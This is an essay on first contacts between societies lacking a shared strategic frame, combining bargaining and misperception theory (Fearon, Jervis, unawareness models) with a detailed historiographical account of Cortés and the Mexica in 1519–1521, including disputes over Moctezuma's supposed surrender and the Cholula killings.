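# First encounters between societies with no shared strategic frame, and their use as analogies for AI powers

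## What two strangers have to guess about each other

A first encounter is the period when societies with little or no earlier contact begin dealing with each other. The best-known case began in 1519, when Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico and marched on Tenochtitlan, the city of the Mexica, or Aztecs. Francisco Pizarro met the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. European crews landed on many Pacific islands in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and in 1853 an American squadron arrived off Japan to end the country's policy of keeping most foreigners out. Scholars also study later conflicts between sides that had known of each other for years but still misjudged each other badly, such as the British invasion of Zululand in 1879 and the Italian defeat in Ethiopia in 1896. Since 2018, some writers on artificial intelligence have used these episodes as analogies for dealings between powers whose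 strength depends on AI.

Neighbouring states that have fought and traded with each other for centuries share a strategic frame, even when they hate each other. A strategic frame is the set of shared understandings that lets two sides interpret each other's moves. Both know what counts as a threat, a gift, a truce, a treaty or a surrender, and roughly how strong each side is. Two societies can share some of these understandings without the rest.

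- Language includes interpreters good enough to carry a conditional threat as well as a price.
- Diplomatic custom covers whether an envoy is safe, and whether a present means welcome, tribute or a request to go away.
- Rules of war cover when fighting has begun, what happens to prisoners and what a beaten side owes.
- Knowledge of relative strength takes in numbers and weapons, and also the allies and reinforcements that might turn up later.
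- Precedent is the store of earlier cases that both sides remember, and that each can expect the other to remember.

Strangers can begin to build a shared frame from their first gestures, as the political scientist Alexander Wendt has argued, but they have to act before it is finished.

A shared frame is not enough to keep the peace. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The Germans understood the warning but did not believe it. As the political scientist Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, they knew Russia had a motive to talk this way whether or not it would fight, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Strangers may not even understand a warning, and people who share a language can still misread one. Jervis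 (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, recalls that in November 1941 Washington warned the American general at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. The general was mainly worried about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that.

Each side has to estimate the other's capabilities and intentions. Capabilities are what a side can do, including through allies, reinforcements and learning. Intentions are what it means to do, including what it would do if circumstances changed. Jervis similarly treats intention as the ways a state feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies, and adds that an actor may not know this about himself. For example, a captain who has come to trade, but who would seize the town if he found it undefended, may not realize he would do so until he sees whether it is defended. A misperception is a wrong belief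 about intentions or capabilities that affects a decision.

### Missing facts, different priors, missing ideas

Sometimes one side lacks a fact that the other has. In 1904 Russian leaders thought their forces almost certain to beat Japan's, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon traces much of the gap to what the Japanese knew and the Russians did not. Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and Japan's leaders understood far better than any Russian how much a decade of reform had improved their untested army. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by sharing what it knew, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese praise of Japanese troops.

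Two sides with the same facts can also disagree because they began with different priors, the probabilities they assigned before seeing the evidence. Suppose two advisers watch some newcomers lay down their weapons, and both think that peaceful visitors are twice as likely to do this as hostile ones. The adviser who began at a 10 percent chance of hostility ends at about 5 percent. The one who began at 60 percent ends at about 43. Both reasoned correctly, but they will give their ruler opposite advice.

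Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model of war in which two nations with the same information disagree about who would win a fight to the finish. Fearon would not count that disagreement as fully rational, because he follows John Harsanyi's principle that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. Whether two rational sides can both be optimistic about a war is still in dispute. Slantchev and Tarar argue in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that they can. Harsanyi's principle is least persuasive for strangers, who have no shared past to give them the same initial beliefs.

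Failing to conceive of a possibility at all, which game theorists call unawareness, is worse than either. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) illustrates it with a small game. Player A can stop, in which case both players get 1, or pass the move to player B. One of B's two possible replies leaves A with nothing. The other is better for A than stopping, and B has no reason to refuse it. If A knows about both replies, A passes the move, but if A has never thought of the good one, A rationally stops and misses the gain. The paper also gives a military example in which the missing possibility is a threat. A side that cannot imagine a technology its enemy has will leave the enemy's best moves out of its plans.

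Unawareness differs from giving something a probability of zero. A chief who has considered and dismissed the idea that a ship's guns could reach his village from the bay can still ask about it, or notice that the newcomers avoid the subject. If the idea has never occurred to him, he can't ask, and he learns nothing from their silence. In standard models of disclosure, a buyer who hears nothing about some quality of the goods suspects the worst, so sellers end up disclosing it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) recounts the finding that this pressure fails when the buyer does not know that the quality exists.

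Ordinary updating needs a prior, and a side has none for a possibility it had never conceived of. Francetich and Schipper use a rule known as reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their odds relative to one another. Suppose a host thought strangers were three times as likely to be traders as raiders, and now learns that they could also be conquerors. Under this rule, he should still think traders three times as likely as raiders. If he gives conquerors 20 percent, traders fall from 75 percent to 60 and raiders from 25 to 20. The rule does not determine what probability he should give conquerors, which is what he most needs to know.

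A side may also suspect that it is missing something without knowing what. Halpern and Rêgo represent this as a "virtual" move in the player's picture of the game. The player guesses how things would stand after that move, much as a chess program scores a position without playing the game out to the end. They suggest that the suspicion may encourage peace overtures. It could also encourage a first strike if the unknown thing seems likely to grow more dangerous.

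Jervis had distinguished similar levels of misunderstanding decades earlier. An actor may lack a concept altogether, which Jervis thought could happen "in the meeting of two dissimilar systems". An actor may know the concept but doubt that it describes anything real. Or an actor may accept the concept but fail to apply it to the case at hand. British and French statesmen in the 1930s, for example, knew that Napoleons were possible but did not think that Hitler was one. Jervis expected the error to be hardest to correct when the concept is missing, though not always slowest, because a side that responds absurdly to something wholly new may, if it survives, soon get plain evidence that it does not understand what it is facing.

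### Bargaining with a stranger

Suppose now that both sides understand what they are disputing and only have to settle how to divide it. Fearon starts from the fact that war is wasteful. If two sides could foresee how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that division beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a settlement they both preferred, as well as why they wanted the prize.

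Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Both think A would win with probability 0.6. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A will accept no less than 50, and B will concede up to 70 because it must keep at least 30. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that give A between 50 and 70, which both sides prefer to war.

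Now suppose A and B disagree about A's chance of winning. A puts it at 0.8 and so demands at least 70. B puts it at 0.4, so it values war at 60 − 10 = 50 and will concede at most 50. No settlement is acceptable to both, although the prize and the costs have not changed.

| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
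| 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 | 70 | range of 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 70 | 50 | no settlement |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 30 | 90 | range of 60 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 70 | 90 | range of 20 |

To state the condition generally, write p_A for A's estimate of its own chance, p_B for B's estimate of A's chance, and c_A and c_B for the two costs of war as shares of the prize. A accepts nothing below p_A − c_A, and B concedes nothing above p_B + c_B. A bargaining range exists when

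p_A − p_B < c_A + c_B.

The two sides can settle only if their disagreement about the odds is smaller than the combined cost of fighting. In the example above, the disagreement was 0.4 and the combined cost was 0.2, so they could not. Two sides that expect high costs can therefore settle despite quite large errors about the odds, while a small error can start a war if both expect low costs. What matters is the cost each side expects, and a stranger can get that as wrong as the odds.

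The lower rows of the table show that misperception need not lead to war. Two sides that each overrate the other have more room to agree than two that judge each other correctly. If A's true chance of winning is 0.4 but both sides believe it is 0.8, they will settle peacefully with B conceding at least 70, though a well-informed B would have conceded no more than 50. A historian who looks only for errors that ended in battle will miss errors like these.

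Agreement about the odds is not enough for peace either. Say both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6, but A knows only that B's loss from fighting is equally likely to be 10 or 40. B would concede up to 70 in the first case and up to 100 in the second. A can demand 70 and be sure of getting it. If A demands 100 instead, half the time B concedes and half the time there is a war worth 50 to A. That averages 75, so A does better to risk the war. Asking B about its losses will not help, since B would give the answer that keeps A's demand low in either case. Fearon concludes that a signal shows resolve only when it requires a sacrifice that a less determined side would avoid, as when a state mobilises troops or signs an alliance. Strangers have a further difficulty, because the receiver has to recognise the sacrifice, and a visitor from another world, unlike an officer who has planned a mobilisation,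 may see only a crowd.

Fearon gives two other reasons rational sides might go to war. One is a commitment problem, where a bargain exists but at least one side would later have reason to break it. For example, a side that expects reinforcements by the next season has trouble making a believable promise not to renegotiate once they arrive. The other, which he finds less convincing, is a prize that the sides cannot divide, such as a throne. All of these explanations require both sides to know what the prize is and to recognise an offer, which is a lot to assume in a first encounter.

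### Whether to let him in

Often the first decision is simpler than dividing a prize. The host must admit a stranger or turn him away. Suppose a peaceful guest brings a gain of 10 in trade or friendship, a hostile one causes a loss of 100, and turning the stranger away yields 0. If q is the chance that he is hostile, admitting him has an expected value of 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q, which is positive only when q is below 1 in 11, about 9 percent.

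Suppose instead that the host believes he could crush a hostile guest and lose only 5. Admission now looks worth 10(1 − q) − 5q, or 10 − 15q, and the threshold rises to 2 in 3. If he puts the chance of hostility at 30 percent but is wrong about being able to crush the guest, he opens the gate expecting to gain 5.5 on average, when he should expect to lose 23. His estimate of the guest's intentions was careful and sensible, but his error about capabilities made a 30 percent risk look acceptable. Later critics who call him too trusting misread him, since he did not trust the guest much.

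This calculation explains why suspicion can be sound policy even when it is usually mistaken. Jervis thought that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, but that correcting the habit might not help them, because the importance of each error depends on its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. If turning away a peaceful guest loses the host 10 and admitting a hostile one loses 100, the host is right to turn away nine peaceful guests for every hostile one.

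Two simplifications favour the host. The example assumes the host can turn the stranger away without harm, but a strong visitor may not accept a refusal. It also keeps q fixed, though a guest's intentions include what he would do if circumstances changed. A guest who arrived peaceful may turn hostile once he is inside and can count the guards.

### How signals go wrong

Jervis offered fourteen hypotheses about how the estimates in these calculations go wrong. The most basic is that decision-makers fit incoming information to the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. He drew partly on an experiment in which people looked briefly at playing cards, some with the colours reversed. They took longer to identify a red spade than a normal card, and some at first mistook it for a normal one. Once they had recognised one reversed card, they identified the others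 much faster.

Jervis did not think governments were stupid to fit new evidence to their existing beliefs. Nobody can interpret a fact without some theory, and a government that revised its views at every odd report would never settle on a policy. He observed that Churchill interpreted each Nazi action this way just as Chamberlain did, but happened to hold the right beliefs. The danger is that the same evidence may fit another theory equally well. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic and assumed this was happening, but the early part of the course was the same for an invasion.

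People also tend to see the other side as more centralised and coordinated than it is. They know about the quarrels and muddles behind their own side's decisions but see only the other side's actions, so they imagine a plan to explain them. In the late 1880s Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each capital tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy. This error is likely to be larger in a first encounter, because a ruler who meets a few hundred armed foreigners cannot tell whether they are acting for their government or defying it.

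People also assume their own signals are clear. After spending weeks on a plan, they come to think its meaning will be obvious to everyone, and when they mean no harm, they struggle to imagine that anyone fears them. Early in the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to keep limits on bombing. Each understood its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed the other side did too.

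Jervis offered these as hypotheses with examples, and did not count how often each error occurs. His cases come mostly from modern diplomacy, between governments that had embassies in each other's capitals. It seems reasonable to expect the same errors to be larger among strangers, who have fewer ways of catching them, but his evidence does not establish that.

Some misreadings never lead to a collision that would expose them. In *Postconquest Nahua Society and Concepts Viewed Through Nahuatl Writings*, the historian Lockhart uses the term "double mistaken identity" for cases where each side assumes that the other's practice is a version of its own and doesn't notice the difference. He studies central Mexico in the generations after the conquest through records that the Nahuas, the larger population to which the Mexica belonged, wrote in their own language. Their basic political unit was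 the altepetl, a small local kingdom. Spaniards saw it as a capital town ruling subject hamlets, which is how they would have arranged it at home. The Nahuas saw it as a whole made up of separate and equal parts, which took turns at every duty in a fixed order. The Spaniards had some basis for seeing a capital, because there was often a cluster of buildings around the ruler's house, the temple and the market, but the cluster had no name of its own and no legal standing.

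For a long time the difference harmed neither side. Spaniards asked the ruler for labourers and got them, and the parts of the altepetl supplied the men in rotation as before. Lockhart describes the result as a "partially unwitting truce", in which each side believed that its own interpretation prevailed. The truce lasted because their institutions were similar enough to work together. Spanish officials failed when they tried to set up the same arrangements among peoples who had nothing close to an altepetl.

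## The Spaniards and the Mexica, 1519–1521

The unwitting truce between Spanish officials and Nahua towns followed a war that destroyed Tenochtitlan. Historians still disagree about what each side thought it was doing before that war, largely because so few people wrote anything down at the time. The only accounts that a participant certainly wrote during the events are Hernán Cortés's letters to his king, Charles V. Cortés had reason to justify his actions in them, because he had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission.

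The most important letter here is the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, which covers the march inland, the stay in the city and the flight from it. Cortés dated it 30 October 1520, four months after the Mexica had driven him out, and told the king that he had lost all his papers in the disaster. He had already promised the king that Moctezuma, the ruler of the Mexica, would end up dead, captive or a subject of the Crown. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) explains that Charles could annex only territory that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. If Moctezuma had submitted in 1519, the Mexica who attacked the Spaniards in 1520 were rebels, and Cortés could lawfully fight them. Cortés therefore had a strong reason to report a submission whether or not one took place.

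No Nahuatl account survives from the 1520s or 1530s. The earliest, the Annals of Tlatelolco, probably dates from the mid-1540s. The longest is Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, which Nahua students of the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled from interviews with old men in the 1550s. Lockhart noticed that Book 12 resembles a fable, with comets, until the massacre at a festival in 1520, and a military record after that. Townsend's explanation is that the old men had probably fought in the war when they were young but had never sat in Moctezuma's council, whose members had died. The good Nahua evidence therefore starts after most of the decisions historians want to understand.

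### Gifts, and a war with Tlaxcala

Moctezuma had kept the sea under watch since the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517. When Cortés landed in April 1519, Moctezuma sent painters to record the number of men, boats and horses, which the Nahuas called deer. He still did not know who the newcomers were. The friar Diego Durán later heard that Moctezuma had asked priests and sages from all over the kingdom to search their books and traditions, and that they found nothing. One man did say that the first explorers had only been scouting a route and that others would follow.

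Cortés had better luck, thanks to two interpreters. Malintzin, whom the Spaniards called Marina, was a local woman who spoke Nahuatl and Maya. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard whom Cortés had found in Yucatán, spoke Maya and Spanish. Every conversation with the Mexica had to go through both of them. *Letter, Hernán Cortés* contains one of only two explicit mentions of Malintzin in all his letters, and in it he calls her "la lengua", the tongue. Through her he learned that the Mexica lived on tribute from other cities and that many of those cities hated them. Moctezuma had nobody who could tell him similar things about Spain.

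In Book 12 Moctezuma sends five envoys to the ships with the regalia of several gods, including a turquoise mask of Quetzalcoatl, the feathered serpent. The Early Nahuatl Library's *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 04* prints the Nahuatl beside Sahagún's Spanish version, with Lockhart's translations of both. In the Spanish, Moctezuma announces that "our lord Quetzalcoatl" has arrived, but in the Nahuatl he says only "our lord". The Nahuatl also calls the newcomer a god, but Lockhart notes that the verb for what the envoys should do can mean either "pray to" or "address politely". Sahagún translated it as worship. The Spaniards at first doubted that the envoys came from Mexico.

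More presents came as Cortés marched inland. He describes four embassies that asked him to stay away, three of them bringing gold. One offered a yearly payment, delivered to the sea or wherever he liked. If the gifts were meant to send him home, they were badly chosen, since each gave him reason to expect more gold ahead. The American historian Matthew Restall doubts that this was their purpose. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, his *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) argues that Moctezuma was trying to draw the Spaniards in, and that he never attacked them directly although he had many chances.

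Cortés made his worst mistake of the march at Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica had surrounded but never conquered. He had left the coast in August with 300 foot soldiers and 15 horsemen. His allies from Cempoala, a coastal town that had thrown off Mexica rule, assured him the Tlaxcalans would be friendly, but Moctezuma's subjects told him to go another way. He sent four messengers ahead and went on even though they had not returned after eight days. The Tlaxcalans killed two of his horses in the first skirmish. Men who said they ruled the province then promised to pay for the horses and told him local people had attacked without orders. He believed them, and a much larger force attacked him the next day.

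Cortés estimated the armies against him at more than 100,000 and then more than 149,000, and reported no Spanish deaths. The historian Grunberg (2022) warns that writers of the period gave numbers only as rough estimates, and these look less reliable than most. Cortés's account of his own attacks on the Tlaxcalans is easier to believe, because he boasted of them. He burned more than ten towns, including one with about 3,000 houses and no warriors, and cut the hands off fifty men he believed were spies.

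The Tlaxcalan general, Xicotencatl, then came to make peace. He told Cortés that his people had fought by day and by night and could not win. He also described what they had lost to the Mexica blockade, including all their salt and cotton. Each side had now learned something about the other's capabilities that it would not have believed from an envoy. Townsend thinks the burning of villages persuaded the Tlaxcalans to make peace, since they could not withstand a second powerful enemy. But the peace also gave them help against the Mexica. The historian Stefan Rinke, as Dyck (2024) reports in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, stresses that the Tlaxcalans and the coastal Totonacs joined the Spaniards because doing so served goals of their own. Restall now regrets even the phrase "native allies", because it was often local leaders who made the alliances.

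Cortés thought he was using the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans, rather than being used by them. Mexica envoys and Tlaxcalan nobles were both in his camp, each warning him against the other, and he wrote that their quarrel pleased him. He thanked both sides in private and let each believe he preferred it. He saw that they were competing for his support, but he depended on each for most of what he knew about the other, and this affected what happened at Cholula.

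### The killings at Cholula

Cholula, a large city on the way to Tenochtitlan, had once been friendly with Tlaxcala but had recently gone over to Moctezuma. The Tlaxcalans told Cortés that 50,000 Mexica troops were hiding nearby and that the Cholulans had dug pits in the road for his horses and piled stones on their roofs. He went anyway, partly to avoid looking weak.

At Cholula, Cortés found a blocked road, a few pits, barricades and piles of stones. His hosts brought less food each day. Then a Cholulan woman told Malintzin that an attack was coming and offered to shelter her. Malintzin told Aguilar, who told Cortés, and a resident whom Cortés questioned in private confirmed it. Cortés locked the city's nobles in a room and had a gun fired as the signal to attack. By his own count, his men killed more than 3,000 people in two hours.

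Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a conquistador who wrote his memoirs in old age, also described a Mexica plot, but put the number of troops at 20,000 (Fitch 2004, *Cholulans and Mexicas Plot to Defeat Spaniards*). Sahagún's informants knew of no plot. In their version, the Tlaxcalans hated the Cholulans and talked the Spaniards into killing them, and the victims came to the temple courtyard without swords or shields (Fitch 2004, *Mexica Account of Cholula Massacre*). Diego Muñoz Camargo, who married into the Tlaxcalan nobility and wrote late in the century, said instead that the Cholulans flayed the face and arms of a Tlaxcalan envoy, and that Tlaxcala asked Cortés for revenge (Fitch 2004, *What Happened in Cholula*). According to Mexica Podcast's *Cholula Massacre*, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas thought that most of the dead were porters and that Cortés had staged the massacre to spread terror.

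Historians can probably no longer establish whether there was a plot. The barricades and stones may have been defensive, because Cortés had arrived with five or six thousand Tlaxcalan warriors, after persuading many more to turn back two leagues away. A city with that army outside had good reason to block its streets and send its families away. The same early moves fitted two different plans, as with the German ships off Norway in 1940. Some of the other evidence came from the Tlaxcalans, who were Cholula's enemies and benefited whether or not there was a plot. The rest came from a warning that passed through two interpreters and from frightened prisoners. The prisoners blamed Moctezuma, who replied that his garrison had moved without his orders.

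### Did the Mexica take the Spaniards for gods?

Moctezuma now let this army into an island city with removable bridges. The best-known explanation is that he thought Cortés was Quetzalcoatl, a god who had gone to the east and promised to return that year. Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's chaplain, was among the first to claim in print that the Mexicans had taken the Spaniards for gods. He published in 1552 and had never been to the New World.

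The critic Tzvetan Todorov gave the story a more sophisticated form in *The Conquest of America*. He denied that the Mexica were naturally inferior and argued that the Spaniards won because they were better at handling signs. In his account, the Spaniards saw communication as between people and asked what they should do, while the Mexica saw it as between people and the world and asked how they could know. He argued that the Mexica therefore looked for omens when they needed to improvise, and that believing the Spaniards were gods paralysed them.

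Townsend rejects both the claim that Cortés was taken for a god and the claim of paralysis. She accepts that Quetzalcoatl was a Nahua deity before the conquest, and that the ritual calendar tied him to the year One Reed, which corresponds to 1519. But she can find no pre-conquest story in which he leaves and comes back. She draws on Susan Gillespie, who studied every sixteenth-century text in which he appears. In the earliest versions, the wanderer who may return is a mortal called Huemac or Topiltzin. Writers first called him Quetzalcoatl in the 1540s, in texts that were not in Nahuatl. The whole story came together only when Sahagún edited the Codex in the 1560s. The Codex also undermines the significance of Cortés arriving in One Reed, since in it an earlier captain, Juan de Grijalva, was already taken for Quetzalcoatl in 1518.

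The Nahuas did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend points out that the Nahuas had to call them something. Nahuas usually identified a person by town or office, and the Spaniards had no known town and no recognisable office. The word could also mean a capricious spirit, or a human being who impersonated a deity in a ceremony. Bernal Díaz tells a story that makes little sense if *teotl* meant only "god", but fits if it could also mean something like a sorcerer. Once the Spaniards had learned the word, Cortés sent some coastal allies a *teotl* to fight the Mexica for them. This was Heredia, an old musketeer with a scarred face, a lame leg and one blind eye, who limped off through the forest firing into the air.

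Nahuas had a reason to say later that their parents had believed it. Sahagún's students came from the families of priests and nobles, who had been responsible for foreseeing such events. It was easier for them to live with a story in which their elders read the omens correctly and despaired than one in which their elders had foreseen nothing.

Townsend also looks at what the Mexica did. Moctezuma received constant reports and sent sorcerers, who fought human enemies and not gods, against the Spaniards. In Book 12 the word for iron appears more often than any other. Her argument about Cholula is weaker. She says that the one city where Quetzalcoatl was prominent was the only one to mount a concerted attack on Cortés as he approached the capital, but Sahagún's informants said that Cholula didn't attack him.

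Her case against the returning-god story is very strong, but it is harder to know what ordinary people thought in 1519, since much of her evidence for a practical interest in Spanish weapons comes from the fighting of 1520 and 1521. Rinke's *Conquistadors and Aztecs* (2023) keeps a modest version of the old idea. As Ramírez summarises it in *Conquest and the Aztecs* (2024), people first addressed the Spaniards as gods, the elites soon saw that they were mortal, and commoners and outlying peoples took longer. Many thought that the Spaniards could become divine for a time.

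Grunberg accepts more of the story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. He cites conquistadors who wrote that the belief weakened Mexica resistance at first, and he thinks it faded mainly after the festival massacre. He adds that Cuauhtémoc, the last Mexica ruler, sent the dried heads of Spaniards and horses around the empire to prove that they could die. Some people may still have needed convincing, though a ruler with wavering subjects would want to advertise a victory anyway. If Rinke is right that the elites quickly saw through the idea, the belief does not explain why Moctezuma let the Spaniards into the city.

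### Why Moctezuma let them in

Townsend's answer is political. Moctezuma had offered tribute, and had apparently tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed while they were still far away. By November he knew that they won battles in the open. He might still have overwhelmed them with numbers, but only with enormous losses, which would have been seen by peoples who tolerated Mexica arrogance in return for peace. A slow or costly victory outside his capital could have brought the empire down. López de Gómara gave much the same reason in the 1550s, writing that Moctezuma feared an uprising by the Otomí, the Tlaxcalans and others.

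In the example of the stranger at the gate, the host lost nothing by refusing. Suppose instead that refusing leads to a battle in which he loses 50. Admitting the guest is still worth 10 − 110q, where q is the chance that he is hostile. The host should now open the gate whenever that is greater than −50, which means whenever q is below about 55 percent. Moctezuma could therefore have decided to admit Cortés without trusting him.

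Inside the city, Moctezuma could also watch the Spaniards closely, and they would depend on him for every meal. Restall suggests that Moctezuma, who kept a zoo, a botanical garden and a household of people with unusual bodies, also wanted to add the Spaniards to his collection. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books finds this too speculative. Restall's explanation does at least have the merit of giving Moctezuma aims of his own.

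### The speech of 8 November

When Cortés and Moctezuma met on a causeway on 8 November 1519, their manners did not match. Cortés dismounted and went forward to greet Moctezuma, but two lords stopped him from touching the ruler. Sahagún's informants remembered the Spaniards taking Moctezuma by the hand and stroking his hair to show goodwill. They also remembered Cortés as a "war leader", a familiar Nahua office. World History Commons notes that the Nahua accounts often look for such parallels between the strangers' customs and their own.

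Moctezuma then made a speech. According to Cortés, he said that his people's ancestors had come from far away under a prince who later left them, that they had always expected the prince's descendants to return and rule, and that Charles must be their natural lord. He promised obedience, opened his robes to show that he was flesh and bone, and told Cortés not to believe stories that he was a god or lived in houses of gold. The Early Nahuatl Library's *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 16* has a similar welcome, in which Moctezuma tells Cortés that he has come to take the seat of authority Moctezuma has been keeping for him. Neither speech mentions Quetzalcoatl.

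Restall argues that the surrender never happened. He told Publishers Weekly that many of the facts he checked turned out to be inventions, or stories that people had spread 500 years ago. According to Grunberg, he even suggests that Moctezuma may have been accepting the Spaniards' surrender. Grunberg's review is hostile and lists many errors, but he too thinks that Moctezuma very probably did not submit. He objects that Restall, by his own admission, found no sign in the archives that Cortés made the surrender up, and that he ignores Nahua sources that support parts of the speech.

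The New York Review of Books raises the harder problem that several soldiers who were present testified that Moctezuma accepted some kind of vassalage. Some of them were trying to damage Cortés at an official inquiry in 1526, so it is hard to believe that they all invented it to help him. But even Cortés's enemies had an interest in the conquest being legal, and all the witnesses had heard the same translation. Their agreement is good evidence of what Aguilar said in Spanish, but much weaker evidence of what Moctezuma meant in Nahuatl.

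Townsend takes a middle position that fits this well. She thinks Moctezuma gave a speech something like the one Cortés reported, because it follows the style of courtly Nahuatl and contains facts about Mexica history that the Spaniards could hardly have known yet. But she rejects the claim that he immediately surrendered. A host who tells a guest that the house is his is being polite and does not expect to give it up. Spaniards knew that kind of courtesy too, but Moctezuma's words reached Cortés through two interpreters, and Cortés badly needed them to be literal.

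### Guests or captors?

The Spaniards stayed in the city for more than seven months, and Cortés claimed to have ruled it for most of that time. He wrote that after six days he decided he would be safer with Moctezuma in his power, since the Spaniards were "somewhat troublesome and difficult to please" and their host might tire of them. Mexica subjects on the coast had killed some Spaniards, and Cortés used this as a pretext to move Moctezuma into the Spanish quarters.

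There are good reasons to doubt the date of Moctezuma's arrest. Townsend, following the historian Francis Brooks, notes that Cortés had men who could build ships but sent nobody with news of his triumph. His letter also alternates between describing Moctezuma as a prisoner and as in charge. While supposedly a prisoner, Moctezuma went on excursions with five or six Spaniards and at least 3,000 of his own followers. Andrés de Tapia, one of Cortés's captains, recalled that no Spaniard went a musket-shot from the quarters without permission. In the Annals of Tlatelolco, the Mexica supply the Spaniards with food, water and firewood as honoured guests, and the arrest comes only when Cortés has to leave for the coast. Durán's figure of eighty days in captivity would put the arrest in April 1520.

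Restall adds that no letter or minute by any of the captains survives from the 235 days before open war. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cortés said he had lost his papers in the flight. Grunberg objects that many witnesses in the archives confirm the imprisonment, but their testimony only counts against the view that it never happened. Townsend accepts that Moctezuma was imprisoned, and cites sworn testimony that soldiers guarded him around the clock that spring. The later date seems more likely, though it does not fit the evidence perfectly. Townsend links the arrest to the arrival of a rival Spanish fleet, and Cortés dated his first news of the fleet to early May.

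Until then, daily life in the city may have suited both interpretations. Moctezuma sent officials to collect gold when Cortés asked for it, and gave him a painted map of the coast the day after he asked about harbours. When Cortés requested a royal farm in a gold-bearing province, Moctezuma's people planted maize, beans and 2,000 cacao trees and built four houses within two months. Cortés saw a vassal obeying him. Moctezuma could have seen himself as a rich host, humouring his guests until they left and learning what they wanted. This resembles Lockhart's double mistaken identity, except that the Spaniards had guns and were growing nervous.

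### A second fleet and a festival

The fleet belonged to the governor of Cuba, who had sent Pánfilo de Narváez with about 800 men and 80 horses to arrest Cortés. Moctezuma's messengers brought the news to Cortés, with drawings of the men and guns. Narváez meanwhile sent word to Moctezuma that he would free him, seize Cortés and go home.

For the first time the Mexica could see that the Spaniards had enemies among themselves. Cortés later heard from local people that they had expected his force and Narváez's to wreck each other, and had planned to destroy whatever was left. The expectation was sensible, and the Mexica had counted the newcomers correctly, but they badly misjudged which side the newcomers would end up on. Cortés marched to the coast, attacked Narváez's camp at night with 250 men, lost two of them, and took most of the defeated army into his own.

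Cortés had left Pedro de Alvarado in command in Tenochtitlan. *Chapter 9 Massacre in Main Temple* (2009), which introduces two Nahuatl descriptions of the attack, recounts that Alvarado's men killed the celebrants at the height of Toxcatl, a great Mexica festival. The Spaniards maintained that they had acted in self-defence, according to LibreTexts' *Remembering the Toxcatl Massacre*. Brewminate, a history website, reports that they claimed the festival was cover for a rebellion. Cortés had justified the killing of an unarmed crowd at Cholula in the same way, as necessary to stop a plot in time. In explaining the revolt in Tenochtitlan to the king, he blames a Mexica plan to exploit his quarrel with Narváez and does not mention any killings at a festival.

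Cholula had submitted after the massacre there, but in Tenochtitlan the Mexica besieged the garrison. When Cortés returned on 24 June 1520, he found the streets nearly empty and the gates gone from the side streets. He disliked this but decided that people were only alarmed and would calm down. His men spent the night celebrating. In the morning he sent a messenger to the coast to report that the city was quiet. Half an hour later the man came back covered in bruises, shouting that all the Indians were in arms.

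### The flight from the city

The two sides negotiated a good deal during the fighting that followed. The Mexica told Cortés that the war would stop if he left the country, but he refused because he suspected they wanted to catch him between the bridges. Both sides might have preferred a Spanish departure to the slaughter that came next, but Cortés could not be sure the Mexica would let him go. When he threatened to burn the city, their leaders replied that, by their calculation, the Spaniards would run out first even if the Mexica lost 25,000 men for each Spaniard. Threats of casualties were not going to move them because they had already accepted losses on that scale.

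Then some of the Mexica leaders asked for peace. They offered to repair the causeways and serve the king again, and requested the release of a captured priest to help arrange it. Cortés let the priest go and sat down to eat. Before he had finished, the Mexica had retaken the bridges. This episode is hard to reconcile with Todorov's claim that the Mexica could not manipulate signs between people.

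Moctezuma died during these days. Cortés wrote that a stone from the crowd hit him while he was appealing for calm, but later Nahua chroniclers said that the Spaniards stabbed him. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards tried to slip out along a causeway, carrying a portable bridge and a great deal of gold. Guards saw them and raised the alarm. Cortés admitted to losing 150 Spaniards and more than 2,000 allies. Townsend estimates that 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans died.

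### The siege

The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could have killed them but let them live. Within days Cortés was attacking towns still loyal to the Mexica. The Mexica offered a year's tax relief to towns that stayed with them, but this did little to help people whose towns Spanish horsemen had already entered.

The Mexica learned quickly. They made extra-long spears to use against horses and steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim. They forced captured crossbowmen to shoot for them or teach them, though the bolts went astray. When they took a cannon, they realized they could not use it and sank it in the lake. They were also not easily impressed. Cortés hoped that a Spanish catapult had terrified them, but Sahagún's informants remembered a stone that went almost straight up and a group of Spaniards jabbing fingers in each other's faces.

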